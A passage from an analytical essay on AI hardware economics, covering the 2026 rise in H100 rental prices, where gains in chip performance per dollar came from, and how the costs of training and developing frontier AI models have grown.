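| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | 5.9 × 10^17 |

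H100 rents fell by about 21% a year from early 2023 to October 2025. They then rose by 38% in five months, returning to their spring 2024 level. A company that signed a contract to rent H100s in March 2026 got 28% less computing per dollar than one that signed in October 2025.

Most observers had expected H100 rents to fall, according to SemiAnalysis. Blackwell chips do more work per dollar, so H100 owners would normally have to cut their rents to compete. But they only have to do so if customers can get Blackwell chips. By March 2026, buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September, and those who still needed computing had to bid for older chips. Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

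A rough calculation shows that rents follow costs only loosely. An H100 that costs $52,000 installed works out to $1.50 an hour over four years. Electricity adds about 15 cents, assuming 1,500 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. These costs total $1.65 an hour, so the October rent of $1.70 left almost nothing for buildings, staff, interest or idle hours. In March the owner of the same chip, often paid for years before, collected 70 cents an hour more than those costs.

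Advertised prices can hide a shortage like this. SemiAnalysis' composite index for the H100, which also includes cloud companies' published prices, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October to March. Cloud companies rarely change their prices for on-demand chips (those a customer can rent without a contract), so extra demand first reduces the number of chips available. From February the price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out.

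The rise affected the largest AI developers more slowly. They often sign contracts for four or five years, so a rent agreed in 2024 stays the same when market rents go up. These contracts cover clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 chips. Most one-year contracts go to smaller customers or to large ones that need extra capacity, and SemiAnalysis considers these contracts the most sensitive sign of a shortage.

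Rents had not returned to their 2025 low by autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual transactions with specialized cloud companies in mid-October. The median advertised price across 36 offers was $3.53. Neither figure is strictly comparable with the one-year contracts in the table, but both are well above the 2025 low of $1.70.

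Prices for newer chips are harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 on 28 November, while SemiAnalysis lists a composite price of $3.68 for the B200 for April 2026. Rents may have risen steeply between those dates, but a difference this large probably also reflects different methods. In March, some customers were already paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200 on the spot market, where companies sell leftover capacity at short notice.

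### Why a shortage can outweigh better technology

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Rents for chips could still rise because demand grew faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

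A simple model of supply and demand makes the connection clearer. Suppose that within a year the supply of computing grows 2.5-fold, and that customers would want four times as much as before if the price stayed the same. They can't all have it, so the price rises until enough of them give up:

change in price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/e)

The exponent contains e, the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. With e = 1, the price rises by a factor of 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6. The factor is 1.26 if customers are more sensitive to price and e = 2, and almost 2.6 if e = 0.5. Better chips hold the price down by increasing supply, but the price can still rise. They may also increase demand if cheaper computing makes new uses of AI worthwhile.

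Demand seems to have been strong and not very sensitive to price in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about three months. It argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. SemiAnalysis sells data on rents and helps arrange rentals, so it has some financial interest in a busy market, but its forecast that rents would keep rising has held up reasonably well.

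The memory shortage also raised the cost of renting chips. By early 2026, contract prices for two common types of server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers, worried about their margins, raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer looked profitable enough. That kept chips off the rental market just when customers wanted more, so rents rose further. Higher rents encouraged other companies to order hardware before it became even more expensive.

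In August 2026, Bloomberg reported in Fortune that the price of servers with Nvidia chips would rise by more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin systems shipped from early 2027, and vary with the type of chip and the amount of memory. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed people familiar with notices from the companies that build servers for customers such as Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Nvidia didn't respond to questions. Bloomberg attributed the rise to the bargaining power of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make most of the world's DRAM, the type of memory these servers use.

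If the price of a server rises by 15%, its performance per dollar falls by 13%. At the trend of 49% a year, better chips make up for that in about four months. The 38% rise in H100 rents offsets almost ten months of progress. Price rises of this size delay the long-run trend rather than end it, as long as they don't repeat every year. New factories should eventually relieve the shortage, though memory makers had increased their output by August and still hadn't caught up with demand.

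Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before the worst of the shortage, and may not reflect it even after Epoch AI adds newer quarters. For every chip except the H100 and H200, Epoch AI uses a single price for all quarters, based on what buyers paid when the chip first shipped in volume. If the GB300 became more expensive in 2027, its performance per dollar in the series would therefore stay the same unless Epoch AI revised the price. The series also excludes the extra cost of memory in the rest of the server, because it covers only the price of the chip module.

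## Where the gains in performance per dollar came from

The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 50% a year, while the cost per transistor has fallen slowly or not at all. The trends can diverge because designers now get much more arithmetic out of each transistor, and because silicon makes up only a few percent of an AI chip's price.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Epoch AI's comparison of Nvidia's P100 (2016) and GB300 (2025) gives an idea of the proportions: about 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the price, or 37 times as much per dollar. The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA's *Inside Pascal* (2016). NVIDIA gives 208 billion for the GB300's processor, or 13.6 times as many. It follows that

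transistors per dollar rose by a factor of 13.6 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.5

performance per transistor rose by a factor of 200 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 15

A 37-fold gain in performance per dollar is 5.2 doublings. Of these, 1.3 came from more transistors per dollar and 3.9 from higher performance per transistor.

The 13.6-fold increase in transistors came from both higher density and more silicon. The P100's die measures 610 mm², so it has 25 million transistors per mm². Nvidia hasn't published the size of the GB300's two dies, but AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* puts the B200's dies, which have the same number of transistors, at over 800 mm² each. If each GB300 die is 800 mm², the density is 130 million per mm², so density rose 5.2-fold and total area 2.6-fold. At the maximum size of 858 mm², the factors would be 4.8 and 2.8. The density gain is about what one would expect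 from the move from TSMC's 16 nm node to its 5 nm generation.

### What the price pays for

The price of an AI chip covers far more than its silicon, so the factor of 2.5 does not measure the change in wafer costs. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the production cost of the GB300's predecessor. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100, and the parts lost when packaging fails about $1,000. The two processor dies cost $900, or 2–3% of the $30,000–40,000 that buyers pay.

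The $900 follows from Epoch AI's assumed wafer price of $17,000 and the 60% yield it considers most likely. A wafer holds about 63 dies of this size, so about 38 work, at about $450 each or $900 for two.

These figures imply about $4.30 per billion transistors. At that rate, the P100's transistors would cost $66, or about 1% of its launch price of $5,700. If transistors had been three times as expensive in 2016, the P100's would still have cost $200, less than 4% of the price. Nvidia could have set both chips' prices about where it did whether or not transistors had become cheaper, and the factor of 2.5 would then be the same.

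Other companies' AI chips have a similar cost structure. Epoch AI estimates that processor dies made up 13% of component spending across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the last quarter of 2025, while memory made up 63%, up from 52% in early 2024.

### The same comparison in other number formats

Epoch AI measures performance in total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. NVIDIA (2016) lists 18.7 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the P100's plug-in card, a TPP of 299. The GB300 performs 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a TPP of 60,000. This is about 200 times the P100's TPP, so Epoch AI's figure depends on the GB300's 4-bit speed.

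Its speeds in other formats follow from the specifications of a rack with 72 of these chips. NVIDIA lists 360,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the rack, or 5,000 trillion per chip, with sparsity, a mode that skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, each chip performs half as many, or 2,500 trillion.

| What the comparison counts | P100 (trillions per second) | GB300 (trillions per second) | Gain in performance | Gain per transistor | Gain per dollar |
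|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in each chip's fastest format | 18.7 (16-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 800× | 59× | 146× |
| TPP | 299 | 60,000 | 200× | 15× | 37× |
| 16-bit operations | 18.7 | 2,500 | 134× | 9.8× | 24× |
| 32-bit operations outside the matrix units | 9.3 | 83 | 8.9× | 0.66× | 1.6× |
| 64-bit operations | 4.7 | 1.4 | 0.3× | 0.02× | 0.05× |

If both chips are compared at 16 bits, performance per dollar grew 24-fold, or 43% a year instead of 49%. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it grew by only 5–6% a year, and each transistor contributed less than before. For simulations that need 64-bit numbers, a GB300 provides about a twentieth as much speed per dollar as a P100.

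Memory per dollar also improved slowly. Capacity grew from 16 to 288 GB and bandwidth from 732 to 8,000 GB per second, but per dollar that is 3.3 times as much capacity and twice as much bandwidth. The large gains are confined to multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, which is most of the computation AI needs.

The most recent gain is narrower still. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 improved on the GB200 only in 4-bit speed and memory, while 8-bit and 16-bit speeds stayed the same. The 4-bit speed rose by 50%, but Epoch AI's figure for performance per dollar rose by only 32%, so the price went up by about 13%. A buyer who works at 8 or 16 bits therefore got 12% less speed per dollar from the newer chip, though it has 50% more memory.

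### Why each transistor does more

Shorter numbers need smaller circuits because the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant digits, a rule that Google Cloud also gives. The circuit multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers, with 24 significant digits each, therefore takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products. By WikiChip's calculation, the standard 16-bit format, which has 11 significant digits, needs 121 products, or 21% as many.

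Multiplier areas match the rule well. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists 7,700 µm² for a 32-bit multiplier at the 45 nm node and 1,640 µm² for a 16-bit one, a ratio of 4.7. The rule gives 576 ÷ 121 ≈ 4.8. Adders shrink less, from 4,184 to 1,360 µm². Together, a 16-bit multiplier and adder occupy about a quarter of the area of the 32-bit pair.

Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed rather than quadrupling it, because the wires and registers that carry numbers to the multiplier shrink only in proportion to the number of bits. In the P100, for example, each 32-bit register can hold two 16-bit numbers, and a 32-bit core works on both at once, which gives exactly double the speed.

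TPP cancels out a doubling like this, so the GB300 has the same TPP at 16 bits as at 8 bits (40,000). But at 4 bits it runs three times as fast as at 8 bits, which raises its TPP by half. Part of this gain came from reallocating silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) reports that Nvidia got the extra 4-bit speed by giving up some performance in other formats, including 8-bit integers. The GB300 performs about 330 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, less than a fifth of the older H100's rate.

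Matrix units contributed more than any other change in the 16-bit comparison. An ordinary core handles one multiplication and one addition per instruction, or two of each with packed 16-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe Nvidia's first matrix units, from 2017, which multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, for 64 multiply-and-adds per clock cycle. The two multiplied matrices contain 32 numbers, and the unit uses each four times. Separate instructions would have to fetch 128 inputs for the same work. Larger units reduce fetching further, since multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiply-and-adds but only 2n² inputs. Google's slides for Hot Chips (2019), a chip conference, describe a unit that performs 16,384 operations per cycle.

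The clock also runs faster. The P100 card reaches 1.3 GHz. Nvidia's specifications imply about 2 GHz for the GB300, since its 20,480 ordinary cores deliver 83 trillion operations per second at two operations per cycle. This accounts for a factor of about 1.5. If the matrix units run at the same clock rate, the rest of the 9.8-fold gain per transistor at 16 bits is

9.8 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 6.5

This is the gain in operations per cycle per transistor, and most of it presumably comes from the matrix units. Multiplying 9.8 by the additional factor of 1.5 at 4 bits gives the 15-fold gain in TPP per transistor.

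None of these figures includes a gain from sparsity, but Nvidia's advertised speeds often do. The hardware can skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. A model gains nothing from this unless a developer prepares it to fit the pattern. On the GB300, sparsity raises the peak 4-bit speed by only a third, from 15,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second.

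### Nvidia's own account

In a 2023 talk, Dally attributed a thousandfold gain in the speed of a single Nvidia chip to four causes. The K20X of 2012 performed 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the H100 performs 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion.

| Cause of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
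|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, including matrix units | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Newer process nodes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

The totals are for different kinds of operation: 32-bit for the K20X, 8-bit with sparsity for the H100, and 4-bit with sparsity for the B200. At 16 bits without sparsity, the H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, only 250 times the K20X's figure.

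The 2.5 for process nodes may leave out some of what manufacturing contributed, although Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, presents it as a sign of how little the gains now depend on manufacturing. The K20X's chip design has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 mm², and the H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm², so density rose 7.6-fold and the number of transistors 11-fold. Dally's slides don't explain the 2.5, which may be an estimate of how much faster the same design would run on a newer node. In that case, the matrix units count as a gain from instructions, even though Nvidia needed the extra transistors to build so many of them.

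Dividing the thousandfold gain by the growth in transistor count instead attributes a factor of 11 to transistors and about 90 to everything else. Design still contributed more than manufacturing, but the gap is smaller than in Dally's version. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so it has an interest in crediting design.

Enthusiasts call the trend "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive. One version puts the gain at a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024, or 138% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit speed with 4-bit speed. Their own highest estimate, for 16-bit operations with sparsity, is 73% a year. They consider comparing different number formats a questionable way to describe past gains and plainly wrong for forecasting, because the formats can't keep getting shorter.

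### How much further these gains can go

In November 2026, Epoch AI judged that most of the easy gains from shorter number formats were over by 2025, with "little or no room to shrink further". A format can't be shorter than one bit. If each halving of the bits keeps doubling the speed, going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips four times as fast, equal to about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year.

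Developers may get more out of the 4-bit circuits they already own, especially in training. To reduce rounding errors, Nvidia's NVFP4 format adds a shared 8-bit scale to every block of 16 numbers and one scale for the whole table, for a total of about 4.5 bits per number. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained in this format on 10 trillion tokens. Its errors stayed close to those of a model trained at 8 bits, and its test scores were comparable on most tasks. Switching to 16 bits near the end of training narrowed the remaining gap.

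This is good evidence, but it comes from a fairly small model. By the usual rule of thumb, the training run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of 10^25. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several methods on models with up to 30 billion parameters and finds that some layers have to stay in a format with more bits to avoid losing accuracy.

Those layers reduce the benefit considerably. Suppose 15% of a GB300's operations in training stay at 16 bits and the rest use 4 bits. The average peak speed is then

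1 ÷ (0.85 ÷ 15,000 + 0.15 ÷ 2,500) ≈ 8,600 trillion operations per second

That is 1.7 times the 8-bit speed, rather than three times. Epoch AI's series already counts the 4-bit speed of these chips, so wider use of 4-bit training would bring the performance developers get closer to the series' figures without raising those figures.

Nvidia's matrix units have already captured much of the gain available from more specialised chips. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an 8-bit matrix instruction and fetching its inputs uses 16% as much energy as the arithmetic. A chip without this overhead would therefore use only 14% less energy for the same instruction (0.16 ÷ 1.16). Google's chips look much cheaper in Epoch AI's series mainly because their price excludes Nvidia's margin.

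Designers can also add more silicon, side by side or in stacks. The processor dies are such a small part of the cost that this works well at first. If Nvidia doubled the silicon in a B200 for another $900 and changed nothing else, the production cost would rise from $6,400 to $7,300, and each dollar of it would buy 1.75 times as many transistors. But as silicon becomes a larger share of the total, the stalled cost per transistor matters more. However many dies Nvidia added, transistors per dollar of production cost could never rise by more than

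6,400 ÷ 900 ≈ 7 times

The real limit is lower, because extra dies also need packaging, power and memory. Or-Bach, whose company promotes stacking, lists further obstacles, including the need to redesign chips around vertical connections and to build in spare parts to replace defective ones.

Dally is more optimistic. In his 2023 slides, he proposes storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. At 4 bits, the largest rounding error would be 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Adding numbers stored this way is harder, because the chip has to convert them back first. He also suggests skipping more zeros and stacking memory on the processor. In 2024, he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to bring another tenfold gain in efficiency, and better models to bring a further 10- to 100-fold gain.

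### Extrapolating from one-off gains

When progress came mainly from shrinking transistors, engineers repeated roughly the same step at every node, so the gains from the last five nodes were decent evidence about the sixth. One-off gains such as matrix units can also produce a high growth rate if several happen to fall within the same nine years, but that rate is weak evidence about how many more will follow.

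A better approach is to extend only the part that can repeat and to add the remaining one-off gains as a separate factor:

future gain = (1 + repeatable growth)^years × remaining one-off gains

One could estimate the repeatable part from the 2.5-fold rise in transistors per dollar from the P100 to the GB300, which is about 11% a year. That rate may be too high now that wafers and memory are becoming more expensive. The table is based on the assumptions that Dally's tenfold gain applies to cost as well as energy and that each one-off gain arrives in full within five years.

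| Forecast of performance per dollar | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the 49% trend | 7.3× | 54× |
| 11% a year, no further one-off gains | 1.7× | 2.8× |
| 11% a year and a threefold one-off gain | 5× | 9× |
| 11% a year and Dally's tenfold gain | 17× | 28× |

With a threefold gain still to come, the forecast is not far below the trend after five years but only a sixth of it after ten. With Dally's tenfold gain, the forecast is well above the trend at first but only about half of it after ten years. A few more good years would therefore be weak evidence that the trend can last.

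Growth of 11% a year is probably too pessimistic, because it leaves out inventions that nobody can predict. In 2016, a forecaster looking at the P100 might have thought that 16-bit arithmetic was the last big step, but matrix units arrived a year later. However, number formats, the largest factor in Dally's account, can only get so small, whatever else is invented, and memory, now the largest cost, has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Growth between 11% and 49% a year seems most likely over a decade, with the upper end plausible for only the first few years.

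## The cost of training AI models

Better chips explain only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. Developers got the rest by spending more, and the cost of the largest training runs now grows about 3.5-fold a year. But training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year. AI companies also spend far more on development than on their final training runs. People use "training cost" for all three costs, so whether training is getting cheaper or more expensive depends on which one they mean.

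### Estimating the cost of a run

Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders work it out from the hardware. To calculate the amortised cost, Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses 28% of its value each year:

value at start = purchase cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip came out)

hardware cost ≈ value at start × length of run in years × 0.32

The 0.32 is the 0.14 rate of loss converted to natural logarithms (0.14 × ln 10). An H100 that costs $60,000, including its share of the server and network, is worth about $43,500 a year after release. A 90-day run then uses up about $3,500 of that value, or 6% of the purchase cost. For GPT-4, the estimated amortised cost of $40 million is a similar share (5%) of the estimated $800 million purchase cost.

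The method requires a price for every chip, but Google has never sold the TPUs in this data. Cottier and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean of a low estimate based on manufacturing cost and a high estimate based on the price of a comparable GPU. For the TPU v4, these estimates are about $2,200 and $12,100, so the mean of $5,200 could be too high or too low by about a factor of two.

Steady depreciation is also a poor assumption during a shortage. For March 2026, three and a half years after the H100's release, the formula gives a hardware and electricity cost of about 86 cents an hour. But a company could have rented the chip out for $2.35 an hour, so using it for training meant giving up income nearly three times the estimated cost.

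*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to 45 models, each among the ten trained with the most compute at the time of its release. Training costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016. A later version of the paper covers 41 models and finds the same growth rate, with a 90% interval of 2.0–2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5- or 2.6-fold a year depending on the version. The uncertain TPU prices matter more, because the growth rate rises to about 3-fold a year when models trained on Google's chips are excluded.

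These figures stop at the end of 2023. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth at 3.5-fold a year for training costs and 5-fold a year for training compute since 2020. The older rate of 2.4-fold annual growth in spending is too slow to fund that much compute. With performance per dollar rising by 49% a year, it would buy only 3.6 times as much compute each year.

xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, allows a rough check on how fast training costs have grown. Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An installed H100 delivers about 8 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar over four years, so a run of that size would use up about $600 million worth of H100s. If the cost of the largest run had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it would have reached about $310 million by July 2025, or $740 million at 3.5-fold a year. The Grok 4 estimate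 is closer to the faster trend, but it depends on how long the chips last and how heavily they are used.

### Spending and better chips

Growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in the computing that a dollar buys:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This agrees well with the measured fivefold increase. Because the factors multiply, their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale. A 3.5-fold increase is 0.54 orders of magnitude and a 49% increase is 0.17, so spending accounts for 0.54 of the total 0.71, or about three quarters of the growth. Training compute rose tenfold in less than a year and a half, which would have taken almost six years with better chips and flat budgets.

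The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers estimate the cost of a run from its chip-hours, which also determine its compute, so the growth rates of cost and compute aren't independent. The figures also cover different years, since the 49% growth in performance per dollar starts in 2023 and the 5-fold growth in compute starts in 2020. With an older Epoch AI estimate of 35% annual growth in performance per dollar, the product would be 4.7, which is also within the 90% interval of 4–6 for growth in compute.

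OpenAI's accounts provide a better test because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates from this capacity that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity therefore grew roughly fourfold a year, while its compute spending grew about threefold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 79% of the growth. These figures cover all of OpenAI's computing rather than single training runs, but the split is nearly the same.

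Epoch AI notes that data on training runs for the most advanced closed models are scarce after early 2025. The 5-fold trend therefore depends mostly on older models, plus a few recent ones whose developers disclosed enough to allow an estimate.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer can also use more compute by training for longer on the same chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. A longer run raises the amortised cost, because it uses up more of each chip's life, but it doesn't require the developer to buy more chips. Dividing the growth in compute by the other two factors, 5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.49), shows that the value of the hardware in use has grown about 2.4-fold a year.

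| Source of growth in training compute | Growth per year | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| More money spent on hardware for the run | 2.4× | 54% |
| Longer runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| More performance per dollar | 1.49× | 25% |
| All together | 5× | 100% |

The figure of 2.4 is close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate that the purchase cost of training hardware grew 2.5-fold a year up to 2023. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers grew more slowly, at 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, but a factor of 1.4 out of 5 is only about a fifth on a logarithmic scale.

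Runs can't lengthen forever, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a company wants the best model it can have by a certain date, and that each run keeps the hardware and algorithms it started with. If these together improve at a rate g, a run of t years is worth

effective compute ∝ t × e^(−g × t)

which is highest at t = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI uses growth of 3-fold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4. The best length is then 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. At that point, training for another month would add about 12% more computing, but starting a month earlier would mean giving up about 12% of progress, so the company gains nothing.

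If hardware improves 49% a year instead of 35%, the best length for a training run drops to 8 months. The length depends more on how fast algorithms improve. It is under 6 months if they improve 6-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, and about a year if they improve only 2-fold.

On Epoch AI's central estimate, the lengthening runs reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because developers can add new chips during a run and, in practice, can probably adopt some new methods too, so they lose less by starting early. But training time can't keep growing 1.4-fold a year for much longer. Once it stops growing, compute grows 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold unless developers increase their hardware spending faster. To maintain 5-fold growth, the value of the hardware in a run would have to grow 3.4-fold a year, compared with 2.4-fold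 now. Developers could achieve this by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

### The price of a given ability

The best data on costs at a fixed level of ability are for running models rather than training them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. Counting tokens matters because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Among the models that offered the best scores for their price, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

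In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell faster, by 13-fold a year. One of the benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, scoring 75% on it cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

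In both analyses, how fast prices fall depends heavily on the level of ability. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. In the data from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, and the price of the lowest range only 1.7-fold. An average like 13-fold a year therefore depends on which scores the researcher includes, and it would be too high for abilities that AI has had for years.

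Prices can also fall without any technical progress. The first company to reach some level of ability can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors pay for part of the 13-fold decline. Such subsidies probably aren't the main explanation, at least for Anthropic. According to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, revenue from Claude, the company's model, covers the cost of serving it.

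Gundlach and colleagues try to remove the effect of competition by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies offer the same model, so its price should be close to the cost of the hardware. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attribute a price decline of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms, defined broadly enough to include better training data.

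Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of completing a benchmark with the newest top models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on the GPQA Diamond benchmark coincided with higher spending per answer.

### Is training getting cheaper too?

The price of AI answers can fall without training getting cheaper. Developers can even lower it by spending more on training. If a company halves a model's parameters and trains it on four times as much text, each output token costs about half as much to produce. But by the usual rule of thumb (6 × parameters × training tokens), the training run takes twice as much compute.

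For training, the most useful number is the one Epoch AI used in its run-length estimate: algorithmic progress of about 3-fold a year, with an interval of 2 to 6. It means that a developer needs about a third as much compute as a year earlier to train an equally good model. Each FLOP also gets cheaper, so

fall in training cost at fixed ability ≈ 3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5-fold a year

or between 3- and 9-fold for the whole interval. At these rates, a model like GPT-4, whose final run cost about $40 million, would cost about $450,000 to train three years later. The interval allows anything from $56,000 to $1.5 million. Training a model of fixed ability thus gets cheaper quickly, but probably not as quickly as running one.

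Researchers disagree about how much of this progress depends on scale. Some improvements save the same share of compute in runs of any size, while others save a larger share in larger runs. For example, a new model design might halve the compute needed at 10^20 FLOP and save a further factor of 1.5 for every tenfold increase in run size. A university training small models at 10^20 FLOP would then see a twofold gain, while a large developer training at 10^26 FLOP would see a gain of about 23-fold (2 × 1.5^6).

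If many past improvements were like this, the 3-fold rate is partly a result of growing budgets. Algorithmic progress would then have been slower for small developers, and it could slow for everyone if the largest runs stopped growing. The low prices of small models are some evidence against this, since they show that small models have improved a great deal. But developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a technique called distillation, so part of that gain depends on someone having first paid for a large run. A single rate for algorithmic progress can't separate these effects, and the lower end of the interval is a more reasonable expectation for a small budget.

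Finding better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

In Tadepalli's equation, if a company quadruples its R&D compute while its researchers do the same amount of work, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.45 ≈ 1.9. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the company would also have scaled up its R&D compute, which brings AI's share below half. The equation's exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. Whatever AI's share, the cost of a training run excludes much of the cost of developing the methods used in it.

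### What companies spend on development

Cottier and colleagues estimated the whole development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Including this extra compute raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million to $90 million.

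Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs from the number of contributors named in each paper, the share of their time they spent on the model and typical pay of about $330,000 a year, including shares. Staff made up 29–49% of the total. The highest figure, which they suspect is too high, is for Gemini Ultra, which has 941 listed contributors. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors grew from 25 to 284 and the hardware cost from $4 million to $90 million, but the share spent on staff hardly changed.

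Company accounts cover all expenses, including those for models that are never released. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
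| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion (30%) | $134 million (43%) | $120 million (38%) |

The figures for the Chinese companies come from documents they had to publish before selling shares. Those for Anthropic are less certain, because Epoch AI assembled them from press reports about the company's projections. They are consistent with another report that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Anthropic's two compute items add up to $6.8 billion, or 43% of the roughly $16 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

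AI companies' spending on compute has risen steeply. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending roughly triples each year, and the company planned to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's compute costs were 58% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*.

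Both companies mostly rent their chips, so these bills include the cloud companies' margins and depend on the rental market. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its whole compute bill for 2025. Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. Rents also cover buildings and maintenance, substantial costs that the amortised method leaves out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, though the other 40% includes networking and electricity, which the method does count.

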